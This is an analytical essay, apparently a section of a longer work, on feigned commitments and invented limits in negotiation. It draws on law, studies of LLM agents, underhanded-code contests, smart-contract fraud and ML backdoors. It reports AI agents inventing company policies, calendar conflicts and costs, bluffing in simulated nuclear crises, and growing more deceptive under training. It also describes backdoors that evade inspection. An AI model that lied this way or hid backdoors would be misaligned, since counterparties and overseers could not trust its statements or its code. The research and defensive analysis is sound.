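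### "I can't" and "I won't" in law

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, a template for the states' own rules, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment says that statements about what settlement a party would accept don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact. Under the Association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), if a company's board has authorised its lawyer to settle for more than $50, she may still say that the client does not wish to settle for more than $50, but she may not say that the board has formally disapproved any higher figure.

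This gives the other side a reason to ask a specific question. A lawyer who will say only that her client doesn't want to go higher may be bluffing within the rules, but she would risk professional discipline by inventing a board vote. Her instructions are normally confidential, though, so the other side may never discover the lie. The rule also doesn't cover the purchasing officer, because it applies only to lawyers.

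US labour law goes further and sometimes lets the listener demand proof. In *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956), a union wanted a raise of ten cents an hour and the employer said it couldn't afford more than two and a half. The union asked to have an accountant examine the company's books, and the company refused. The Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's finding that the company had failed to bargain in good faith, though it added that each case depends on its own facts.

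The Board later distinguished employers who say they can't pay from those who say they won't. In *Nielsen Lithographing* (1991), it held that an employer who claimed only that higher costs would put it at a competitive disadvantage did not have to let the union inspect its books. Employers can therefore avoid inspection by saying they won't pay, but this gives a union less reason to concede than saying they can't. The *Truitt* remedy also requires records to inspect. A company keeps accounts whether or not it expects a dispute, but an officer's orders may exist only in his memory of a phone call.

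### How often do negotiators invent limits, and does it pay?

Inventing an alternative can have the same effect as inventing a limit. A buyer who says he can get another house for $226,000 is claiming that he would walk away rather than pay more. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked for such claims in negotiations over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. They ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared them with human negotiations from an earlier study. o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%.

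There were so few negotiations that these differences amount to a handful of conversations. The models invented alternatives more often when the researchers left out details of the house and its neighbourhood, perhaps because the models then had fewer true arguments to use. Each model bargained with itself, so the experiment can't show whether a model that lies does better against one that doesn't.

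Invented restrictions seem to be much more common in customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as service agents for companies that would profit by denying customers what they were due. In one case, a customer had a right to a refund on her card, and the agent made up a policy about opened packages. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew the correct answer, so they would not mistake ignorance for lying.

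With only a business incentive and no instruction to lie, the models lied in about a quarter of the conversations on average. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. When the researchers told the models to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%, though GPT-5.5 still never lied. In seven of the eight types of business, 82–96% of the lies included an invented policy; in debt collection, agents relied more on pressure. These percentages combine lies told with and without instructions, and those told without instructions included invented policies less often.

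An agent that says "Our policy doesn't allow it" is in effect claiming a limit on its authority. Here the customer, also a simulated agent, could look up the real policy at any time, but the researchers varied how much she trusted the company's agent and therefore how readily she looked. For the 11 models that lied most under the incentive alone, raising her trust from low to high cut the share of lies she caught from 72% to 32% and raised the share that succeeded from 18% to 58%. A written rule that anyone can read is therefore a good defence against such lies, but only if listeners actually read it.

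The scheduling negotiations in *Inter-Agent Influence* give the best evidence on whether feigning commitment benefits the agent. Two AI assistants had to agree on one of eight meeting slots, and each could see only its own employer's calendar. Each employer's favourite slot clashed with the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suited both. The researchers told some assistants to represent their employer's preferences accurately and others to hold out for the favourite slot. Of those told to hold out, some had to be honest and others were allowed to lie.

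| Instructions to the assistant | Got its favourite slot | Got another acceptable slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Hold out without lying | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| Hold out, lying if useful | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |

The jump from 2.7% to 69.7% overstates the value of lying, because the liars also had orders to hold out. Compared with assistants that had the same orders but no permission to lie, the liars succeeded nearly twice as often and had fewer than half as many failed negotiations. On a scale that gives 1 for the favourite slot, 0.5 for another acceptable one and 0 for anything else, the honest assistants with orders to hold out scored 0.51, the same as the fair ones, while the liars scored 0.78.

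How often the listener gave up the slot depended a lot on which model it was. When the other assistant was told to hold out honestly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the slot in about 1% of negotiations and usually offered a compromise instead. When the other assistant could lie, Sonnet gave up the slot in 53% of negotiations, and the two other listeners, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, did so in more than 80%.

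Graders found a false statement about the world in 67% of the negotiations where lying was allowed, but they counted invented appointments together with all other false facts, so it is uncertain how many of the lies were about availability. Many probably were, since the calendars were the main thing the assistants had to argue about. The count also excludes statements that mislead without being false, like the one about the movable appointment in *Trilemma*.

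### What can a signature prove?

The seller could ask the officer's principal, the director, whether the limit is real, but she gains as much from the claim as her officer does. She may also confirm the limit truthfully and later change it. Insisting from the start on bargaining with someone who can sign achieves more, because it removes the excuse that the decision-maker is absent. American federal judges can similarly require a party or its representative to attend a pretrial conference, or to be reachable, to consider a settlement.

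If the officer is a software agent, the seller could ask to see signed instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides for these in the form of "mandates", which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as digitally signed records that prove what a user told an agent to do. A user might sign one that lets an agent spend up to $300 on a plane ticket while she is away. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, the mandate for the final payment contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so it fails verification if used for a different purchase.

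Such a record is useful for checking an agent's claim to have permission, but much less useful for checking a claim to lack it. A mandate for $16,500 proves that the company signed it, but not that the officer has no second mandate for $20,000 or that the company will refuse to sign one next week. Showing the mandate can also cost the company money, because a seller who would have taken $16,200 now knows that he can get $16,500.

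Better records don't solve this. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes that agents support their claims with entries from a log they can't write to. In a test with 712 false messages, the system accepted only ten, all of which cited something that had been true but no longer was, such as a software test that the code had passed before a later change made it fail. Ghosh says the log can't prove that a situation still holds, or that something doesn't exist, because the sender chooses which entries to show. An agent can use the log to prove that a manager approved refunds of up to $200, but not that nobody approved more.

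A third party could instead enforce the limit at the moment the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with AI agents that fixed software and then published it. In twelve cases, the owner withdrew permission to publish before the agent acted. A service that checked only the state of the software published all twelve fixes, while one that also checked for a current permission published none. The agents were not warned about another twelve withdrawals, and in eleven of these they published to a test site for which they had separate permission.

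A payment service with the same kind of check could stop the officer from paying $17,000, so he really couldn't concede. But the system accepts any valid permission, so the payment would go through as soon as the director issued a new one. Its guarantees also assume that whoever issues permissions is honest, and here the buyer issues them.

The limit would bind the director too only if the payment service promised the seller that it would reject any higher payment for the house until a fixed date, whoever signs for it. Like a bond, this would commit the company as well as its officer, as long as the company has no other way to pay.

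## Do current AI agents bluff about what they will do?

AI agents sometimes invent appointments and company policies to avoid giving way. Those are false statements about the world, whereas a feigned commitment is a false statement about the agent itself. Feigned commitments are easy to confuse with broken plans and empty promises. If an AI purchasing agent tells a seller that it will stop at $16,000 and later pays $17,000, it has broken a stated plan, which it may have meant when it spoke. If it promises to call back tomorrow but has no way to run tomorrow, the promise is empty. If it says that it has locked its budget at $16,000 and knows that it hasn't, it is feigning a commitment. Researchers have measured broken plans and empty promises in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, but have paid far less attention to feigned commitments.

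### Broken announcements

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games in which the members of a small group each announce a choice and then choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

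Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They went through the possible announcements one by one, told the model which one it had made, and told it to maximise its payout. The other players existed only as a line in the prompt describing what they had announced. So the models never decided to mislead anyone, and there were no actual players to mislead. The researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one of its own too, but a model might give more weight to a promise it had actually made.

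The 56.6% figure also depends on how many options each game offers. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the group shares it equally. In a group of three, a player gets back only half a token for each one it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever it has announced. Five of the six possible announcements (one to five tokens) conflict with that choice, so a selfish player breaks its word in 83% of scenarios, the same rate as GPT-5.

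A player that ignores its own announcement will depart from it half the time in a game with two options and 83% of the time in a game with six. Three of the games had two options and three had six, so such a player would average 67%. GPT-5-mini averaged 67% and matched the expected rate in every game, so it probably ignored its announcements.

Other models were somewhat influenced by what they had supposedly said, but not always sensibly. Qwen3-30B kept all its announcements in the token game, to its own disadvantage. In a game about visiting a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't crowded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every three- and four-player scenario. Half of those switches would have cost it money if the other players had done what they announced.

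GPT-5.1 then graded the models' explanations for 20,428 departures. Most showed little or no sign that the model knew it was breaking its word. The explanations were brief and may have left things out, but they are consistent with many models working out the best move and ignoring the announcement.

In the game most like Chicken, somebody has to volunteer. Volunteers get nothing, while players who refuse get $1 if someone else volunteers and lose $5 if nobody does. Announcing a refusal is therefore like Ann's "I'm going straight". In groups of three, departure rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-235B to 67% for Llama-3.3-70B. Since the other players couldn't respond, the experiment doesn't show whether a firm announcement would have made anyone else volunteer.

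### Threats in simulated crises

In a February 2026 experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model chose what intention to announce and privately chose an action, which could be different. Each side decided without seeing the other's current choice, so an announcement mainly affected what a rival expected later.

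Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Rivals rated Claude's and GPT-5.2's recent announcements "highly credible" about half the time, but Gemini's only 21% of the time.

A model bluffs only if it does less than it threatened. If it does more, it has given false reassurance. Payne separated these two cases for Claude, using a scale on which 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

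| Level of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Part of this pattern arises because the table sorts moves by how drastic Claude's action was, whatever it had announced. If Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then only moved some troops, the bluff would appear in the top row, with the mild actions. This sorting leaves little room for mild actions to exceed what Claude announced, or for drastic ones to fall short of it. The table shows that Claude sometimes bluffed and often did much more than it had said it would, but not that it was honest about small matters and deceptive about large ones.

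It is also unclear how much of this was deliberate. Payne quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy, but in that passage Claude describes going well beyond the action it predicts from its opponent and doesn't mention its own announcement. Gemini did describe its unpredictability as a tool, much as Nixon had hoped to use his. But the researcher's briefing had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing the role.

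In one game, GPT-5.2's record of bluffing misled Gemini. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a move at level 350 and made one at level 80. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of announcing more than it did and predicted a purely conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear campaign at level 725 and chose it. A random accident built into the game then raised the attack to all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but its final announcement was true.

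The models had little to gain from bluffing in these games, because their opponents rarely gave way. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to testing empty threats. It describes a game about shared resources in which agents could announce future attacks on their neighbours, and some could see how often a neighbour's past announcements had been true. Agents deceived one another even without permission to lie. Permission mostly increased bluffs and diversions, and had less effect on direct betrayal. Announcements made extinction less likely but didn't stop the fighting, so even unreliable threats may have helped the agents survive.

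In both experiments, the agents stated their intentions, which is different from claiming to be bound to carry them out. A leader who announces a nuclear strike, for example, hasn't claimed that he can no longer call it off.

### Bargainers that misstate their limits

Agents have a more natural reason to claim a fixed limit when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and each bargained against a copy of itself. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that contained its opponent's.

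GPT-5.2 graded the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were rare. There was no human comparison, so ordinary hagglers might have scored about the same.

The informed side got only 28–42% of the gains from trade, although bargaining theory predicts it should get most of them. When both sides knew both limits, each got roughly half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side drifted towards it. Misleading statements didn't prevent this, but the experiment had no group of informed bargainers that had to be honest, so dishonesty may still have helped a little. The scheduling experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* did compare liars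 with honest agents with the same orders, and the liars did much better.

One conversation contained something close to a feigned commitment. Neither side knew the other's limit, and a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 named a minimum price about $1 higher than the lowest it could accept. This resembles the house buyer who claims that he can't go above $16,000. The seller was lying about its costs if it only meant that a lower price would lose it money, but it was feigning a commitment if it meant that something prevented it from accepting less. Bargainers seldom make clear which they mean, and the honesty score doesn't distinguish between the two.

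### Do training and competition favour lying?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the gains it won. Suppose a seller would accept $2 and a buyer would pay $3. In tests where only the buyer knew both limits, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents. Where only the seller knew them, training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. One trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyers lost money.

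The trained model may not have become better at lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the harm came from its offers and that its language stayed bland. In an example from a version trained to play both roles, the polite messages barely changed, but the prices went beyond what the other side could accept. The judge saw both the prices and the messages, so some of the fall in honesty may reflect tougher demands. Similarly, in Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible bargainer imitates a stubborn one by refusing to concede, without needing to say anything false.

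When the trained model played both sides, its tougher bargaining also led to fewer deals than the untrained model made, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains. The researchers trained only one model and switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might respond differently.

Agents can also learn without training, by rewriting their own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) studied this with six models that bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and the auditor, who knew what each bidder could really do. After a round of bidding, each agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions once.

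Without any instruction about lying, the models won 2–10% of contracts at first and 20–48% after the revision. The share of their statements containing something false rose for all six models, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The lies seem to have been deliberate more often than in the announcement games, since Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in its private notes 80% of the time.

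Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can outperform once everyone uses it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it included only a single revision and the client never learned from having been cheated. As with Enquist's animals, bluffing may help the bluffer while it is rare but not once it becomes common.

Agents also won when the researchers steered them towards honesty. Gemini won every contract this way, but the auditor found more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four without steering. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of partly dishonest agent. However, strategies steered towards deception transferred better to new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won all its contracts in nine unfamiliar scenarios after learning to deceive, but only 67% after learning to be honest.

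These lies were about a bidder's abilities, costs and schedule. Competition that rewards them might also reward false claims to be bound. But a client may reject a bidder that can't do the work, whereas a bargainer who claims to be bound wants the other side to give in because refusing would hurt them both.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed how to detect an agent's empty promise from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools. For example, a chatbot makes an empty promise when it says it will send a reminder but has no way to send one. To detect a broken plan, an observer has to wait and see what the agent does.

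Without tools, the small open-weight models made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done the task in another 8.7%. Human graders were more lenient than the automatic grader, but the combined failure rate was at least 31.5% even on the most cautious count.

These statements are false, but there is little reason to think they are strategic. A bluffer in Chicken gains something if the listener believes her, but the chatbot gains nothing if the user relies on the reminder and doesn't set an alarm. It had no reward to pursue in these tests, and it would have failed to send the reminder regardless of its goals. Telling the models about their set-up also prevented many of the failures. A bluffer would not need this kind of information, because she already knows that she is free to back down.

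Even when the models had a tool for scheduling reminders, they failed to use it for about 8% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. They could have kept these promises, but they had set up nothing to make that happen. Telling the models the facts about their set-up didn't help. A checker that rewrote faulty replies did help by removing the promise, but it didn't make the models schedule the reminder.

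A user may miss an appointment as easily through a chatbot's mistake as through a lie, but the difference matters for predicting what the agent will do next. Better information should reduce empty promises made by mistake, while an agent that feigns commitments could use it to choose lies that are harder to expose.

### The missing test

None of these experiments lets an agent choose between binding itself and falsely claiming to have done so, and no published test seems to. Experiments in which agents submit programs to play for them come closer, because a program can really restrict what its owner does.

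There is even less evidence on models released since the summer of 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol never falsely claimed to have completed a task in the 5,860 replies that Tang and colleagues collected, but it had nothing to gain by lying. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in bargaining and trade. It scored bargains from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. When both sides learned each other's exact limits instead of only that a deal was possible, Grok 4.7's average fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Newer models evidently differ in how they use such information, but the scores measure only outcomes, not whether the models lied about their limits.

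A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent playing Chicken a tool that permanently removes its option to swerve. The agent could message its opponent before they chose, but the opponent couldn't see whether the agent had used the tool. If the agent said "I can no longer swerve" without having used it, the claim would be false. Researchers would detect this by comparing the agent's messages with its tool calls, as Tang and colleagues did with a chatbot's promises.

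The researchers would also need to rule out an honest mistake. They could ask the agent beforehand whether it could still swerve, much as the customer-service experiment checked that each model knew the real policy. Then they could vary how much the agent gained from being believed. If it made the false claim just as often when its opponent's choice didn't affect its payoff, it would probably be confused or repeating a familiar phrase. If it made the claim more often as the gain rose, that would be good evidence of bluffing.

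## Can published code look binding when it is not?

An agent can support its claim to be bound by publishing the program that will make its choices. A listener who reads the program no longer has to take the agent's word, as long as the program is what it seems to be.

### Programs that read one another

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) describes the ideal case, in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by replacing only their own.

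Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without programs, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both submit the copy-checking program, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program makes the copy-checking program defect, and gets at most 1.

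The same idea works in Chicken. Ann submits a program that swerves if Ben's program is an exact copy of it and otherwise goes straight. If Ben submits a copy, both swerve and get 0. With any other program, he gets −1 at best.

Checking for a copy takes no understanding of the other program, but it is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs different. Later researchers therefore designed programs that cooperate when they can prove something suitable about the other's code. In all these schemes, a published program binds its owner only if

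- the code on show is the code that runs,
- it does what it appears to do, and
- it controls the outcome.

If Ann shows Ben's program a copy of itself but runs a program that always defects, she gets 5 and he gets nothing. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that research on cooperation between AI systems often assumes agents can commit to running particular code. In practice someone may have to vouch for the code, and an agent could bribe that person to misreport it. Hardware and cryptography can provide some evidence of which program is running, but the other party still has to understand the program.

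### Code that misleads its readers

Programmers have held contests to show how hard it can be to detect hidden misbehavior in code. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write short C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. The 2015 round was based on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty, under which inspectors scan each warhead before its destruction to check that it is real. The scans would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so a computer compares them with a trusted reference and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write a comparison program that worked properly in general but accepted a fake warhead under conditions the host country could arrange.

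*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains why, of more than 40 entries, Linus Åkesson's program of about 60 lines won. Two parts of the program used the same name for different number formats, so the comparison ignored half of each scan and shrank the differences in the other half. A warhead could therefore pass with most of its nuclear material missing. The rest of the program correctly implemented a standard method.

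An official at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, warned that a program like this could let states take credit for disarming without doing so. The group's announcement, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, adds that no standards existed for reviewing such software.

Entrants to the contest explained their tricks in a separate file, so the results don't measure how often reviewers miss a planted flaw. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) gives a better idea of how hard such flaws are to find. Wheeler studied entries from a 2004 contest in which programs had to miscount votes while seeming to count them correctly. He knew the programs were malicious and had the organiser's hints, yet still found some flaws hard to locate. For four entries, the organiser's explanation was wrong or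 misleading, or the published code didn't contain the flaw.

Five simple measures, including compiler warnings and a ban on easily confused characters, caught 30 of 40 flawed programs. Wheeler thought only three of the programs would have got past both properly working tools and a suspicious reader. However, he chose the measures after studying the tricks, so they would probably catch fewer new tricks.

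Testing published code can't replace reading it, because whoever plants a flaw can choose one that the expected tests won't trigger. David Wagner and Ka-Ping Yee once added a bug to voting software for a study of code review. In Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner explains that they picked one that wouldn't show up in the trial count that election officials commonly run before a vote.

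The Underhanded Solidity Contests apply the same idea to smart contracts, many of which are written in the language Solidity. In the 2020 round, entrants had to design something very close to a hidden exit, a way of upgrading a contract that seemed to take control away from any single account but secretly left one in charge (Heintel, 2020, *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*).

*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) describes the best of the 16 qualifying entries. The winner, by Robert Forster, appeared to make the owner wait a month before new code took effect. Invisible characters changed the order in which part of the program appeared on screen, so reviewers didn't notice that the program swapped the day and the month. The owner could therefore replace the code much sooner. In the runner-up, by Jaime Iglesias, an administrator needed the owner's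 consent to upgrade the contract, but the contract recorded that consent where the administrator could alter it without asking.

A judge noted that Solidity's designers could block the winning trick by changing the language, and Wheeler reports that they had already used the 2017 contest to improve their tools. But new features also create new ways to hide flaws. Solidity's *Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* describes a round about flaws that depend on a new kind of temporary storage.

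### Tokens whose creators keep control

Smart contracts also provide the richest record of fake commitments outside contests, because the blockchain keeps the code and every transaction. People who create and sell digital tokens often reassure buyers by limiting their own power. For example, they may promise never to issue more than a fixed number of tokens, and the contract is supposed to enforce that limit.

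Some creators of digital collectibles secretly issue more tokens than their declared maximum. *A Deep Dive into NFT Rug Pulls* (2023) examines frauds in which creators took buyers' money and abandoned the project. In 628 of these projects, or 8.4%, the creators had secretly exceeded the maximum.

A creator can also "renounce" ownership of a contract, usually by replacing the owner's address with one that nobody controls. This achieves nothing if the code keeps the creator's address somewhere else and still gives it an owner's powers. The contract for a token called Dogecoin 3.0 stored its owner's address under the misleading name "_sender". The owner also created tokens with a function whose name suggested that it destroyed them. More than 300 people invested, and they lost nearly $70,000. According to *Comprehensive Analysis of Rug Pull Causes, Datasets, and Detection Tools in DeFi* (2024),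 no detection tool then available could have caught the scheme.

Other contracts let people buy a token but not sell it. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Squid Game token, whose contract stopped ordinary holders from selling to the exchange but exempted the developer. Losses exceeded $3.3 million.

An obvious check is to buy a little of the token and try to sell it. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) labels about 30,000 tokens by combining this test with a search of the code for known tricks. But a test sale shows only what the contract allows at that moment. In one contract that Wu and colleagues analysed, sales could go through until the owner changed a setting. Reading the code should reveal the setting, but *From Viral to Void* (2026) notes that creators may scatter the malicious parts across several functions or outside libraries, so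 that nothing looks wrong at first glance.

### Code that changes after inspection

The rules of an Ethereum contract can sometimes be changed, even though such contracts have a reputation for being permanent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) explains that nobody can alter a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but that programmers get around this with proxies. A proxy passes every request to a second contract, which contains the actual rules. Whoever controls the proxy can redirect it to a contract with different rules without changing the proxy's own code.

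Developers can have good reasons to make a contract replaceable, such as being able to fix bugs, and the contract is a fake commitment only if its owner passes it off as permanent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, studied 57,118 proxies with published code and found that developers had upgraded only 583 of them, about 1%, most often to add or change features. But an owner who has never replaced the code still can, and the lack of past upgrades doesn't show whether the owner will never do it or is waiting for enough money to arrive.

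The takeover of Tornado Cash in May 2023 shows how replaceable code can defeat a public review. The service mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of its TORN token vote on changes, and each proposal comes with a program that runs if the vote succeeds. An attacker submitted a proposal that was supposedly the same as one that had already passed, but it contained an extra function, as The Block reported in *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). The security firm Neodyme explains that this function let the attacker delete the program and replace it with another.

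The proposal passed on 20 May. The attacker then gained 1.2 million votes, which Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* describes as more than all the legitimate votes. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) puts the theft at 483,000 TORN, most of which the attacker exchanged for other cryptocurrency worth about $890,000. The attacker then unexpectedly proposed giving control back, and that proposal passed on 26 May.

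Voters could have seen that the proposal allowed a replacement program, though they could not have read that program in advance. OpenZeppelin (2023), another security firm, advised reviewers to look for such self-deleting code in proposals that seem harmless. A reviewer who finds it can reject the proposal without knowing what the attacker plans to run instead.

### What reading the code cannot reveal

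Even a perfect reader of source code can miss a backdoor, because the computer runs machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from that code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor when it translates the program that checks passwords. It also adds this behaviour to any new version of itself that it translates. The source code of both programs can then contain no trace of the backdoor.

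Wheeler proposed rebuilding the suspect compiler with the help of an independent one and comparing the results, a countermeasure he described in 2005 and developed further in 2009. This works if the second compiler doesn't have the same backdoor, but reviewers still have to check the source code.

The problem is worse for AI systems that learn their behaviour, because it depends on huge numbers of values set during training instead of written rules that people can read. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer could supply a model that performs as well as an honest one but changes its answer when the input contains a secret signal. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test that only tries inputs and looks at the answers can tell the two models apart. For some simple kinds of model,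 even someone who can examine every learned value can't find the backdoor. The paper did not prove this stronger result for large language models.

Suppose Ann trains a bargaining model that refuses every price above $16,000 unless the offer contains a signal only she knows. Ben could test it for years without seeing it accept a higher price, but Ann could still send the signal whenever she would rather pay more than lose the deal.

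There are partial defences against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a way to neutralise them while a model is in use, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study how to remove them without first detecting them. These methods suit a customer who has bought a model and can decide how to run it. Ben doesn't control how Ann's model is run, so cleaning it helps him only if she agrees to use the cleaned version.

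Finally, code that runs exactly as published may not bind its owner if it doesn't control everything that affects the outcome. Sun and colleagues give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. But an auctioneer who can see the bids can raise the price to $99 by adding a fake bid of that amount, even though the program still follows its published rule.

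### Short proofs and AI auditors

The simplest defence is to make the program so short that there is little room to hide anything. Tennenholtz's example needs only one comparison. Longer programs can be formally verified, which means writing a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property and having a computer check the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a tester thought to try. Trying to prove that no upgrade can happen within a month of the announcement would have exposed the trick in Forster's program, because the way text looks on a screen doesn't affect a proof checker.

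A formal proof about a contract's code guarantees only the property that someone specified. An owner might prove that a contract never releases a deposit early and then use a proxy to switch to another contract. The listener has to work out which properties a real commitment needs, and one of them is that nobody can replace the code.

AI auditors can look for problems nobody has specified. TrapHunter, published in July 2026, compares a token's code with a standard version and uses a language model to judge whether the differences look malicious. Wu and colleagues tested it with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 269 malicious contracts containing 501 labelled traps. On average it found 85% of the traps, and 82% of its reports were correct. On a measure that combines the two, where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.46 and 0.60 for two older tools.

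TrapHunter was much less reliable for some kinds of trap. When it reported that a contract tampered with people's balances, it was right only 28% of the time. The researchers point out that legitimate contracts also change balances in unusual ways, for example to pay rewards. Because all 269 contracts were malicious, these figures don't show how often TrapHunter would wrongly flag a legitimate one.

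The detection rate may also be too high. TrapHunter tests suspected traps by running them on a copy of the blockchain. With GPT-5, this confirmed 373 of 436 suspected traps. Wu and colleagues call the other 63 false alarms, but their 87% detection rate for GPT-5 counts all 436 as real. If the 63 were false alarms, the rate was only about 74%. However, the three models made different mistakes, and all three missed the same trap in only 27 of 501 cases. All three now have stronger successors.

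An imperfect auditor can still be useful to Ben. Suppose that only one in ten programs that seem to bind a driver really does. Suppose also that the auditor passes every genuine program and misses 15% of fakes. Out of 100 programs, it passes the 10 genuine ones and about 14 of the 90 fakes, so a pass raises the chance that Ann is bound from 10% to about 43%. In the original game of Chicken, Ben should swerve if that chance is above 18%, so a pass changes his best move from driving straight to swerving.

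This calculation assumes that Ann submits her first attempt. If she can use the same auditor before submitting, she can keep revising a fake until it passes. Once most fakers do this, a pass is very little evidence that a commitment is real. Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some checks private, which makes it harder to rehearse this way.

### AI agents that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read strategic code. They collected 239 programs that people had written to play a repeated version of Tennenholtz's game, and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% when they scrambled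 every name in the code.

This is good evidence that models can follow a program's logic without helpful labels, though they did worse on programs that made random choices. It doesn't show that they can spot deception, because the test covered only one very friendly opponent, and a program with a hidden exit might cooperate with that opponent and defect against others.

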